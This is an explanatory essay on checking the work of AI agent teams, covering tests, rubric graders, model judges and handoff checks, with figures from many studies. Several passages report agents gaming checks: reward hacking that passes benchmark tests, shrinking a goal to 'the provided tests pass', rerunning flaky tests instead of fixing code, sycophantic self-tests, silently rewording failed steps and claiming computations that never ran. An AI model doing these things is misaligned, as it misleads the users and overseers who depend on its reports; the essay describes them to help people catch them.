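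An agent can get an answer without understanding it. Li, Wang and colleagues also quizzed the agents on the requirements in a separate run. When an agent answered correctly, its code met the requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when it answered wrongly. An orchestrator could do something similar with little effort by asking a worker, before it starts, what should happen to person 41.

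Users won't answer endless questions, so the choice of question matters. *Asking What Matters (2026)* trained a model to favour questions that affect the outcome and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. For the workshop, it is worth asking whether to keep a waiting list, but probably not which database to use.

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can state its assumption, mark it as inferred, and carry on. The danger is that it turns an assumption into a check without saying so. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The experts' criteria required a request for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so the answer that requested the rate failed and one based on an assumed rate of 3% passed.

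Some unwritten requirements follow from the situation, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. *Rubricon (2026)* has a technique for finding others. A model writes an answer that satisfies the current list, an independent reviewer notes what is missing from it, and another prompt turns the valid omissions into new criteria. For the workshop, it would start with a page that meets R1 to R5 as written but still sends Dana a confirmation. A reviewer who tried that page could well come up with I1.

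An open question at the end of the list helps too. One of the lists that Asgari and colleagues tested included a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all the omissions that the list's author hadn't foreseen. After that check was deleted as vague during self-review, the catch rate for those omissions fell to between 8% and 25%. But the judge could compare the report with a full inventory of the system. No such inventory exists for a wish that the user never expressed, so the best remaining option is to show the user the table, including the inferred rows, before the workers start.

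## Choosing between executable checks and a model's judgement

A short program can carry out the check for some rows of the requirement table. For instance, the script that signs up 41 people gives the same result every time it runs on the same page. But a program like that can't check whether the confirmation email would make sense to someone who has never been to the venue. A model can at least assess that, though its answer may vary between runs.

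### What executable checks detect

An executable check compares what the product did with what someone decided beforehand it should do. For work by coding agents, Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end, property and differential tests. Querying the final state is also useful, and tau2-bench does this to establish whether an agent actually issued a refund.

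| Check | How it works | Example for the sign-up page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end test | Goes through the product as a user would | Open the page, enter a name and address, press the button, and look for the confirmation in the inbox. |
| Property test | Generates many inputs to try to break a rule that should always hold | After any series of sign-ups, there are as many confirmations as database entries. |
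| Differential test | Gives an old and a new version the same inputs and compares the results | Send last year's sign-ups through last year's page and the new one, and compare the two lists. |
| Query of the final state | Looks directly at the files or database that the work left behind | List every address that has a confirmation but no database entry. |

Osmani would choose end-to-end tests over the others because a broken feature is unlikely to pass them. A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself, often with a stand-in for everything around it, like the email worker's simulated sign-up. In an earlier essay, *Agentic Verification* (2026), Osmani notes that such a test can pass on a broken feature because the agent's code and the test reflect the same misunderstanding. End-to-end tests also make failures easier to diagnose. A unit test may report only a timeout, while an end-to-end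 test can save a screenshot of a payment form that never loaded.

End-to-end tests are slower, though, and they sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Osmani warns that an agent faced with unreliable tests learns to rerun them instead of changing the code. An end-to-end test also covers only the path it follows. The orchestrator's single trial of the sign-up page was an end-to-end test, and it passed.

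Property tests are better at finding paths that nobody thought of. The developer states a rule, a library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs, and when one breaks the rule, the library reduces it to the smallest input that still does. On the sign-up page, the smallest failing input would be one person signing up twice, which produces two confirmations and one entry. The generator has to repeat addresses, for example by drawing them from a short list, because if every address were new, the rule would hold until the 41st sign-up.

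Many programs share a few such rules. Encoding and then decoding a value should return the original, a balance should never go below zero, and retrying an operation should have the same effect as doing it once. Agents can also infer rules from existing code. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that did this and found real bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. A badly chosen rule doesn't help, however. The broken page, for example, never violates R4 as the user worded it.

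Differential tests suit migrations, where the new system should behave like the old one. Osmani advises feeding both systems random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring differences such as whitespace, and keeping a list of approved changes. The old system, including any faults it has, then serves as the standard.

A query of the final state doesn't rely on anything the agents wrote about their work. In the workshop example, it would find Dana's address as long as someone had first signed up a 41st person. But it can't show whether the page was usable, because the database can be correct even when visitors can't read the form.

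None of these checks covers a requirement that nobody wrote down. But once R5 has its own row, its end-to-end test fails at the first step because there is no download button.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

The simplest model judge reads a record of the work and returns a score. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the scores that one recent method gave to 180 runs of command-line jobs. 139 of the scores were between 0.45 and 0.55, and in 14 of the 36 jobs the two best runs scored less than 0.02 apart. Scores that close together are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting work, and a worker can't tell from a score what to fix.

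A rubric grader gives a verdict on each item in a list of criteria. Anthropic includes one in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. *Define outcomes*, from Anthropic, describes how the user supplies a job description and a rubric. After each draft, the service starts a grader in a separate context window, so that the working agent's choices don't influence it. The grader scores each criterion independently and explains what failed. The agent then revises, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes or the rounds run out (three by default, 20 at most). A job that runs out of rounds ends with a draft that never passed, so an orchestrator has to check why the job stopped.

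Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show a complete run in which an agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics and quoting its sources. The task description called for "named-operator economics", but the rubric specifically required the net income or loss of a particular charging company, cited to the company's annual or quarterly report on the US financial regulator's website. For every citation, the grader had to open the linked page, find the quoted words, and decide whether they supported the claim.

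The grader rejected the first draft because it discussed demand charges, which electricity companies levy on peak use, without giving a figure, and because it cited a news site for the company's loss. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader recognised it as a press release the company had filed there. The third draft passed, after about 13 minutes in all.

That approval was too generous. The brief put the company's loss at $126.7 million, but the quotation cited for this was only the heading of a financial statement, which gave the title, currency and dates and no loss figure. The figure may well be elsewhere on the page, but the rubric required the quoted words themselves to support the claim, and the grader reported that all six quotations did. A program that checked the quotation for an amount of money would have rejected it.

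Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default. A grader told only to check that the brief covers demand charges can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source. The criterion has to specify what counts as proof, such as a price per kilowatt. It shouldn't prescribe a command, because if the command isn't available, the check never runs and nobody notices. They also recommend listing what the grader should ignore, since it may otherwise keep sending work back over style.

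The grader in this run used tools, and some judges depend on them almost entirely. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes a built-in procedure in which Claude builds the application, runs it and observes the change. Another Anthropic feature, the reviewer, compares Claude's statements with saved files and the log of what ran. It can flag a result that Claude claimed to have computed when nothing had run, or a citation that doesn't support its claim.

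A judge of this type can collect the same evidence as an executable check, but a model still decides what to open and how to interpret it. Its verdict covers only what it looked at. A confident closing message may also sway the judge, as happened with Advani's judges, or the judge may share the worker's misreading of the request.

### Anthropic's figures for a separate grader

Osmani's November article describes how Anthropic's Claude Code team uses tests and model judges together. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Osmani argues that a developer who has to check everything personally can run only one or two agents at a time, but can run dozens or hundreds if the agents can verify their own work. The article is a company's account of its own product. In its only measurement of what a separate grader adds, the success rate was up to 10 points higher than with ordinary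 prompting, and the hardest tasks gained most.

*New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the grader's public release, reports gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations in Anthropic's internal tests of structured file generation. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting scores. Files like these suit a rubric because many of their requirements are explicit. The gains don't show how much a grader would help with code, or with work that several agents have merged.

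It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the grader's judgement. Osmani credits the separate grader, but Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, credits a gain of the same size to the service as a whole. A grader that rejects a draft also gives the agent another attempt, which could itself improve the result. A fair test would let the comparison agent revise just as many times without a grader.

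### *Agent-as-a-Verifier*: a verdict from fixed rules

Sun and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, built a system in which models propose and run checks, but an ordinary program computes the verdict. It gives six separate jobs to language models and limits what each of them receives:

1. The system saves the task statement, the log of the agent's tool calls, its final answer and the files it left behind. Where possible, it also saves the state of the files before the run.
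2. An *extractor* rewrites the run as a set of claims, each linked to the claims it relies on. Ordinary code adds a claim for every recorded tool call, with a digital fingerprint of the result, so that claims about what happened rest on the log and not on the agent's summary. The extractor finishes before any check runs.
3. A *compiler* turns each claim into conditions to check. The final claim is that the job is done, and for this one the compiler receives only the task statement and information about the starting state. It doesn't get the agent's answer, log or files, so the agent can't shrink the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".
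4. A *critic* attacks the conditions from both sides. It tries to describe a product that meets them all and still fails the task, or a correct product that fails one of them. Each successful attack leads to a repair, within a limit of four rounds.
5. For each condition, an *oracle* proposes a way to check it, an *executor* carries out the check, and a *judger* reviews whether the check was faithful and sufficient.
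6. A program applies fixed rules to the reviewed evidence.

R4 is the clearest example of the critic's job. If the condition were "everyone in the database has a confirmation", the critic could point out that the broken sign-up page meets it and still sends Dana a confirmation.

Each condition also specifies the evidence it needs. "Record" evidence comes from the log of the run, while "world" evidence comes from inspecting the product. The database worker's saved test output is record evidence, and a fresh count of the entries is world evidence. Record evidence can't settle a condition that requires world evidence, in either direction. The program then assigns one of five verdicts:

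| Verdict | When the program assigns it |
| --- | --- |
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, and at least some of it comes from the product itself. |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is weaker, such as a careful reading of the code. |
| Partial | Every condition that the system could check holds, but the environment didn't allow it to check the rest. |
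| Unverified | A check crashed or failed its review, or all the evidence comes from the log. |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a compulsory condition is false. |

No model can award a pass directly, but models still write the conditions, choose the checks and review the evidence. If a model writes a wrong condition, the verdict will be wrong even if the rules are correct.

Sun and colleagues ran their main experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs, with five recorded runs of each. The system had to pick a run that had passed the benchmark's tests. In 53 jobs the choice made no difference, because all five runs had passed or all five had failed. In the other 36, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* picked a passing run in 30, compared with 24 for a method that scored transcripts using the same model, GPT-5.6-luna. Over all 89 jobs, the totals were 80 and 74. The scoring method's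 best published result, with a different model, was about 78, or about two fewer than *Agent-as-a-Verifier*.

Sun and colleagues' counting method may also have helped their system. When several runs tied for first place, a job counted as a success if any of them had passed. Ties are more likely with a handful of verdicts than with fine-grained scores, so they may account for some of the system's lead.

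Picking the best of five runs is also a different problem from deciding whether to accept a single merged result. A second experiment is closer to that decision, because the verifier checked an agent's claims during the run and returned any counterexamples. The agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems with the verifier and 8 without it. On CyberGym, where agents have to trigger known software flaws, it completed 45 of 50 tasks instead of 37. On Terminal-Bench it completed 73 of 87 jobs instead of 63, though the effect varied by job, as 16 succeeded only with the verifier and 6 only without it.

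Each job ran once in each condition, and the runs with the verifier took about ten times as long. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the software also sent an agent back to work when it tried to stop without an approved result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra time. Sun and colleagues list a comparison with equal computing effort as future work.

The saved evidence shows what went wrong in the main experiment's six wrong picks. In two jobs, the system verified a failing run by comparing the agent's work with files the agent had produced. In two others, it refuted the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally. One of those runs was a program that imported `sys`, a standard Python module the task statement didn't name. In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run in the test environment. In a small follow-up, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra,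 corrected some errors but repeated the circular comparison and the overly literal reading.

### What passing tests leaves open

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* also rejected a program that had passed all of the benchmark's own tests. The task was to write a fast function that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The task statement gave an equation every answer had to satisfy.

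The benchmark's correctness tests reset the random number generator each time, so they used only one matrix per size. Its speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers. Sun and colleagues' executor tried 4,083 matrices and found a small one for which a rounding error produced a wrong eigenvector. That matrix's entries differ by a factor of about 10²⁴, so few users would encounter the fault. Sun and colleagues call the program a case of reward hacking, meaning that it exploits the scoring. An ordinary unfixed bug would look much the same, although the agent delivered the code after its own stress test had shown this sort of failure.

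Tests that the worker writes are even weaker, because an agent that misread the request repeats the misreading in the test. *Verification-First Engineering* uses the term "sycophantic testing" for tests that match the code the agent has just produced, whether or not that code meets the requirement. In the workshop example, the email worker could test that pressing the button sends a message. That test would keep passing, and high test coverage would make the fault look less likely.

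Agents often write tests that print values for them to read, rather than checks that pass or fail. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements per task and about 5 assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false. All five models whose test files the study compared wrote more print statements than assertions.

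Writing more tests didn't lead to more solved bugs. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the bugs, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because this compares different models, Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 with a prompt that asked for new test files. It started writing them on 466 of the 500 tasks and solved 359 bugs, the same number as before. It solved 27 bugs it had previously missed and missed 27 it had previously solved.

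Two other models were told not to write new test files. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer bugs while using about half as much input text, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the data for Kimi don't rule out a loss of up to 6 percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests. Agents seem to use the new files mostly to see what their code is doing, so an orchestrator shouldn't count them as evidence that the code does what the user wanted.

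Even when work passes tests that other people wrote, those people may not accept it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

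That estimate allows for disagreement among reviewers. METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Relative to that baseline, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when tests did. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which a user who only wants a working page might not care about. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

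The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews. METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. More recent models still struggle to meet maintainers' standards on hard tasks. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post about a benchmark of that name, reports that the best model in June 2026 scored 13.4% on the hardest part, which judges changes by whether a maintainer would merge them.

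The studies by METR and by Chen and colleagues both relied on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that benchmark material has reached the models' training data. The studies are therefore a poor guide to how often agents succeed in general.

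Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that the tests accompanying a change in an open-source project often check for that particular change, so they can reject a different but correct solution. A worker whose solution fails this way may spend its time imitating the expected one. On the sign-up page, a test that required the exact words "You're in!" would wrongly reject the email worker's message if it said "Your place is confirmed".

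### A rule for each type of requirement

A program should do the checking if someone can write down beforehand what a wrong result would look like. A model has to check for failures that can only be recognised by understanding what the result means, and it should have to point to the evidence.

| Type of requirement | Who or what checks it | Example for the sign-up page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | End-to-end and property tests, followed by a query of the final state | After 41 sign-ups there are 40 entries and 40 confirmations, all for the same people. |
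| Format | A program that reads the output | The downloaded list opens as a spreadsheet with a name and an address in every row. |
| Factual content | A program for exact matches, and a model with access to the sources for meaning | The email gives the date and room from the organiser's notes, and its directions agree with the venue's map. |
| Taste | A model with a rubric or an example to compare against, and then the user | The page looks as if it belongs with the organiser's other pages. |

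People most often use a model unnecessarily when checking format. Anthropic's example of a good criterion for its grader is that a data file contains a price column with numeric values. A few lines of code can check that, without the risk that a model will judge it too leniently.

Factual content usually needs both executable checks and a model's judgement. In the fast-charging brief, a program could have opened an address and searched for the quoted words. The model correctly decided the harder question of whether a document was an annual report or a press release, but then missed that a heading contained no figure. If code had handled the exact matches, the model would have had only questions of meaning to answer.

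Executable checks are often unavailable for matters of taste. Anthropic says its grader also works for requirements such as matching a company's writing style, but it gives no accuracy figures for such requirements. Giving the agent a concrete reference helps. For user interfaces, Anthropic recommends providing the intended design and a way to take screenshots, so that the agent can compare its work with the design and adjust it, usually over two or three rounds. The user still has to approve the result, since the rubric only approximates what the user likes.

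When a result needs both kinds of check, the programs should run first, because they take little compute to repeat and the model can use their output as evidence. The model then judges only the remaining rows. Its approval shouldn't override a failed test. If the test itself is wrong, as with "You're in!", someone should correct it and run it again, so the change is on record.

Sun and colleagues let their system refute a result only on conclusive evidence, and a checking stage can apply a similar rule to the model's objections by asking the judge to turn each one into a test. For example, if the judge objects that the page sends confirmations to people without places, it can run the 41-person script. If the last person receives a confirmation, the objection stands and the test joins the permanent set. If the judge can't demonstrate the problem, the checking stage reports the objection to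 the user as a doubt and doesn't block the work.

The Claude Code team combines the two in a similar order, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Failing tests block a change. Several Claude agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A classifier determines, based on risk, whether one person, two people or nobody has to approve the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Those figures also come from Anthropic, and they cover the whole process, so they don't show how much the tests or the model reviewers contributed.

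Some requirements can't be checked by either method, for instance because the real email service isn't available during the test. The orchestrator should then report that requirement to the user as "not verified", with the reason, instead of letting a model judge guess that the email would have arrived.

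## Checking each result when one agent hands it to the next

A handoff check uses tests and model judges to check one worker's result against that worker's brief before any other agent builds on it. Tests and model judges can also run at any other point in a job.

### What the checker receives and what follows a failure

The checker needs the brief, the result, whatever the worker received from earlier steps, and a way to inspect the work itself.

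*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a checker that compares each result on four points:

- whether it meets the objective of the step
- whether the inputs to the tool fit the user's intent and the tool's own rules
- whether the tool ran without errors and returned the expected format
- whether the outcome respects limits such as access permissions and business rules

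When a result fails, the planner learns which point failed and why.

The right response depends on the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Response | In the workshop example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker made a mistake that the check can describe | Send the work back with the error and let the worker retry | The database accepts a 41st entry, and the worker receives the failing test. |
| The worker repeats the same mistake | Reassign the subtask to another agent or a stronger model | A second agent rewrites the limit of 40. |
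| Something the worker needs doesn't exist | Add the missing step to the plan | The email worker has no account to send from. |
| The brief is wrong | Replan | "When someone signs up" has to become "after the database has saved the entry". |
| The attempts have run out | Stop and report what failed | The user learns that nobody could confirm R4. |

*Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) automates several of these responses for a single agent on a long job. Its verifier receives the user's instruction along with the current goal. If the goal no longer serves the instruction, the agent returns to the parent goal and checks that one before acting. If the goal is right but something blocks it, the agent adds the missing prerequisite, as long as it is concrete and not already on the list. When the verifier is unsure, the agent tries the current goal rather than inventing a new subgoal. If that fails,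 it retries locally a few times before diagnosing the problem, since a single failure may be temporary.

Retries need a limit because they can't fix some failures. *Soteria* (2026) formally verifies an agent's plans and was tested on airline tasks with up to eight retries. When the planner could build on fragments that had already passed verification, 48.5% of plans passed at the first attempt and 95.6% within the retry limit. When it had to write each plan in one piece, the figures were 23.3% and about 63%. Most of the remaining failures in the first group were syntax errors, which a retry can fix. In the second group, plans kept failing because they didn't meet the specification, which takes a new design to fix. These checks covered plans rather than finished work, but the same lesson applies to both. If the same substantive objection comes back twice, another retry is probably a waste.

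An agent that can't complete a step may also replace it with an easier one. Afoud and Wu's controller reports a failed step as failed without rewording it, because they think silent rewording is how agents come to make up values.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system built around handoff checks. A planner model splits the task into subtasks and records which depend on which. It also names every input and output so that a later worker can refer to an earlier result without guessing its format.

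For each subtask, the planner writes the checks along with the brief. Some are short Python programs that test the type, format or value of the output. Others are plain-language instructions for a model judge, such as to confirm that a summary mentions certain facts. On one set of hard programming tasks, the system ran about 14 Python checks and 2 model checks per task. On questions about news articles, it ran about 7 model checks and hardly any Python checks.

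A subtask then goes through these steps:

1. The coordinator, an ordinary program, gives the worker its brief and the named results it depends on. The worker normally doesn't see the whole task, although the planner can list the user's raw request as an input.
2. The worker returns its result in the agreed format.
3. All the checks run. The subtask passes only if every one of them passes.
4. If any check fails, the worker tries again with its earlier output and the error message or the judge's explanation. It gets three attempts.
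5. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the old plan and a record of the failure, and writes a new plan. Work restarts from the beginning.
6. After five plans, the system reports failure.

With these limits, a plan with four subtasks can use up to 60 worker runs (4 × 3 × 5) before the system stops. Typical use is far lower, averaging fewer than two plans per task on every benchmark.

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five benchmarks: multi-step questions about news articles (MultiHopRAG), two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). GPT-4.1 planned the tasks and the weaker GPT-4o-mini carried them out. The table compares VeriMAP with three alternatives: GPT-4.1 working alone with tools, a planner and workers without checks, and the same team plus a general model judge that used each brief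 as its criterion.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, no checks | Team, general judge | VeriMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiHopRAG | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Without checks, the team did worse than one strong agent on all five benchmarks. Checks recovered the loss, and VeriMAP beat the single agent on all five, but its lead was only 3 of 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and 0.4 points on Olympiads. The 9.8-point gain on Olympiads reported in the paper's introduction comes from a separate test with OpenAI's o3 as the planner, where VeriMAP scored 68.4% and o3 alone scored 58.6%.

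With other planners, too, VeriMAP sometimes scored lower than the planner model working alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, against 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. With o3 as planner, it scored about six points lower on HumanEval than o3 alone. Evidently, a strong model can solve some tasks more easily than it can plan them for a weaker model.

VeriMAP's lead of up to 12 points over the team with a general judge is better evidence for specific checks. But of the two teams, only VeriMAP had the named, structured inputs and outputs, so some of its gain may come from clearer handoffs rather than from the checks.

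When Xu and colleagues limited VeriMAP to one plan, with no replanning, its score fell from 40.5% to 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 41.2% to 32.0% on Olympiads. The team with the general judge gained nothing from replanning on BigCodeBench-Hard because the judge accepted every wrong program and so never triggered a new plan.

VeriMAP's checks still let many errors through. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the published percentages imply that the checks accepted 17 wrong programs and rejected 16 correct ones, out of 74 tasks. On Olympiads, they accepted about 277 of the 294 wrong answers. This rate overstates how often the checks missed errors at each step, because the system retries until the checks pass, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones the checks can't detect. Even so, more than half of the Olympiad answers that passed every check were wrong. A planner can easily write a check that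 an answer is a number, but checking that the number is correct may take as much work as solving the problem.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a check succeeded because it had information from an earlier step. The problem asks for a value of *x* that never solves (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever *a* is. A worker solved for *a* and looked for values of *x* that make the denominator zero, which gave 2 and −2. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, so −2 solves the equation for every *a* and is a wrong answer. The general judge saw only the result of that step, found it reasonable and let −2 through. In VeriMAP's plan, the next step also received the equation from the first step, and a Python check on the resulting expression caught the error. After getting this feedback, the worker dropped −2.

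### A checker that sees only a step's files

Hsiao, Roberts and Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory describe ProcLLM in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025). The system follows a written procedure that breaks a job into steps. Each step has an "effect", a sentence describing what should be true once the step is complete, and a list of "effect files". When the agent triggers a check, a model judge receives only that sentence and the contents of those files. If the check fails, the agent gets the feedback and continues the step. The whole job has a limit of 100 actions.

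Hsiao and colleagues chose this design to make verdicts more consistent and to spare small models a long context. It also keeps out the agent's closing message, which swayed Advani's judges. Its weakness is that the judge can compare the work only with what is on the list, as three of ProcLLM's own steps illustrate:

| Step | What the judge receives | What it can't detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a departing flight | The agent's notes, the user's request and the problem specification | Little, as long as the notes are accurate |
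| Move one group of units in a war game | The agent's notes | Whether the moves reach the target in the user's request |
| Complete the travel plan | The final answer and the problem specification | Whether the flights match the dates in the user's request |

The last row matters most because earlier steps compare the agent's notes with the request, but the final answer is a separate file. If the agent copied the wrong flight number into that file, the answer could still have the right format, satisfy the specification, and pass. Adding the request to the final step's list would fix this.

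VeriMAP's planner tries to avoid this problem by including information about the whole task in the checks for each part, but this works only for what the planner has interpreted correctly. Giving the judge the original request takes little extra work, and the judge then relies less on another agent's summary.

On 43 simplified travel requests, the open model GPT-oss-120b completed none when given only a single general instruction. With the written procedure, it chose an acceptable first flight in 81.4% of requests, both flights in 60.5%, and both flights and a hotel in 39.5%. But Hsiao and colleagues didn't test the judge separately from the procedure. Without the procedure, the model often got stuck rereading the same two files, so much of the gain may come from being told what to do next.

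### How errors grow between agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, across six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the independent design, the agents did not communicate, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed the agents over several rounds and cross-checked their outputs before combining them.

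The best-known result from Kim and colleagues is that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with central coordination. The factor is an estimate, from run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so it doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also define a simpler ratio, the failure rate of several agents divided by that of one, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

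Their average success rates follow a similar pattern. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0%, and centrally coordinated agents on 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as the single agent. Central coordination prevented these extra failures, but on average it did no better than a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns.

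Central coordination also changed the kinds of error. The rate of failing to use information established earlier was 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Someone comparing several outputs would likely notice both kinds of error.

The study supports checking before merging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the orchestrator also assigned the work and ran further rounds. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results, the error factor had no significant effect of its own.

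Singh and Pawar (2026) isolated the checks more directly in *The Hallucination Snowball*. In their pipeline, one agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. The researchers altered 346 figures right after the first agent extracted them. For example, a cost of $63.1 billion might become $71.2 billion, and the second agent would calculate a growth rate from the false number.

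With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. When a program compared the numbers with reference values after every handoff and passed any correction to the next agent, 16.2% remained. When the same program ran only at the end, 58.4% remained.

That last comparison is not decisive, because no agent ran after the final check to correct the errors it found. In a separate experiment, a similar program still flagged 67.1% of the false figures in the finished text, so an end check that sent the report back for repair might have done much better. The program also had the reference values, which few orchestrators have.

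The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed false figures independently, only 10.6% would have got past all three, but 23.1% did. Repeating the same kind of check mostly finds the same errors again. It is better to put one check where the facts are still in their original form and make any later check a different kind.

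In about a third of the cases that a check caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't replace it with the correct one, which left a gap in the report. So the checking stage has to look at the repaired work too.

A wrong check can do more damage than a missing one. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested handoff checks that used only fixed rules from a written contract, in six simulated workflows such as insurance claims and hospital triage. One rule stopped a payment of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. But Elina read all 94 cases in which the checks had halted the work and found that 35 were false alarms. Of these, eight came from rules that treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing data. Four came from comparing a correctly refused claim with the amount due on a valid one.

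If those halts count as failed work, the workflows with checks scored lower than those without in four of the six cases. The first version of the paper had reported gains in all six, because three of its scoring programs credited halts that hadn't stopped the planted error. A false alarm was especially harmful here because it ended the job. In a system with retries, it would usually just lead to another attempt. But if the check rejects every correct result, the worker runs out of attempts or learns to produce a wrong one. Elina recommends starting new checks in a mode that only records what they would have stopped.

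### What ten checked subtasks add up to

If a job has ten subtasks, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If a handoff check catches 80% of errors and every caught error is repaired, the chance that a subtask ends with an error falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten subtasks are right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

These figures assume that the ten briefs together cover the request. If the orchestrator splits the request correctly only 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds at most 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.90). Parts that meet their briefs can still fail to fit together, which would lower the figure further.

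| Handoff checks | All ten subtasks right | Whole job right, if the split is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Catch 50% of errors, repair all of those | 78% | 62% |
| Catch 80%, repair half of those | 74% | 59% |
| Catch 80%, repair all of those | 90% | 72% |
| Catch and repair everything | 100% | 80% |

The third row shows why repair deserves as much attention as detection. A check that catches 80% of errors but leads to a repair only half the time does less good than one that catches 50% and always leads to a repair.

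The weakest assumption is that subtasks fail independently. Elina uses the same multiplication but calls it useful only as intuition, because agents reuse one another's results and an early error can grow. Without checks, the chance of complete success would be 95% if all ten subtasks failed together or not at all, and 50% if no two ever failed in the same run. The 60% lies between these extremes. A shared misunderstanding might concentrate failures in fewer runs, as in the 95% case, but a checker with the same misunderstanding won't catch any of them.

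Even perfect handoff checks can't raise the success rate in the last column above 80%, because each one compares a result with a brief. They stop errors from spreading, but they can't find a requirement that no subtask contains, such as the download in R5.

Finding such a gap requires checking the split itself. Afoud and Wu's design does this with a model judge that reads the plan before any work starts and decides whether the steps would answer the question if they all succeeded. In the ten-subtask example, a plan check that led to the repair of half the bad splits would raise the share of correct splits from 80% to 90%. The success rate of the whole job would rise from 72% to 81%, a slightly larger gain than perfect handoff checks would give.

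A judge can miss a gap in a plan too, so finishing the plan doesn't prove success. *Goal2Skill* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects, checks each subtask against the evidence, then checks whether the overall goal was met after the last subtask.

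## Assigning reviewer and tester roles in software agent teams

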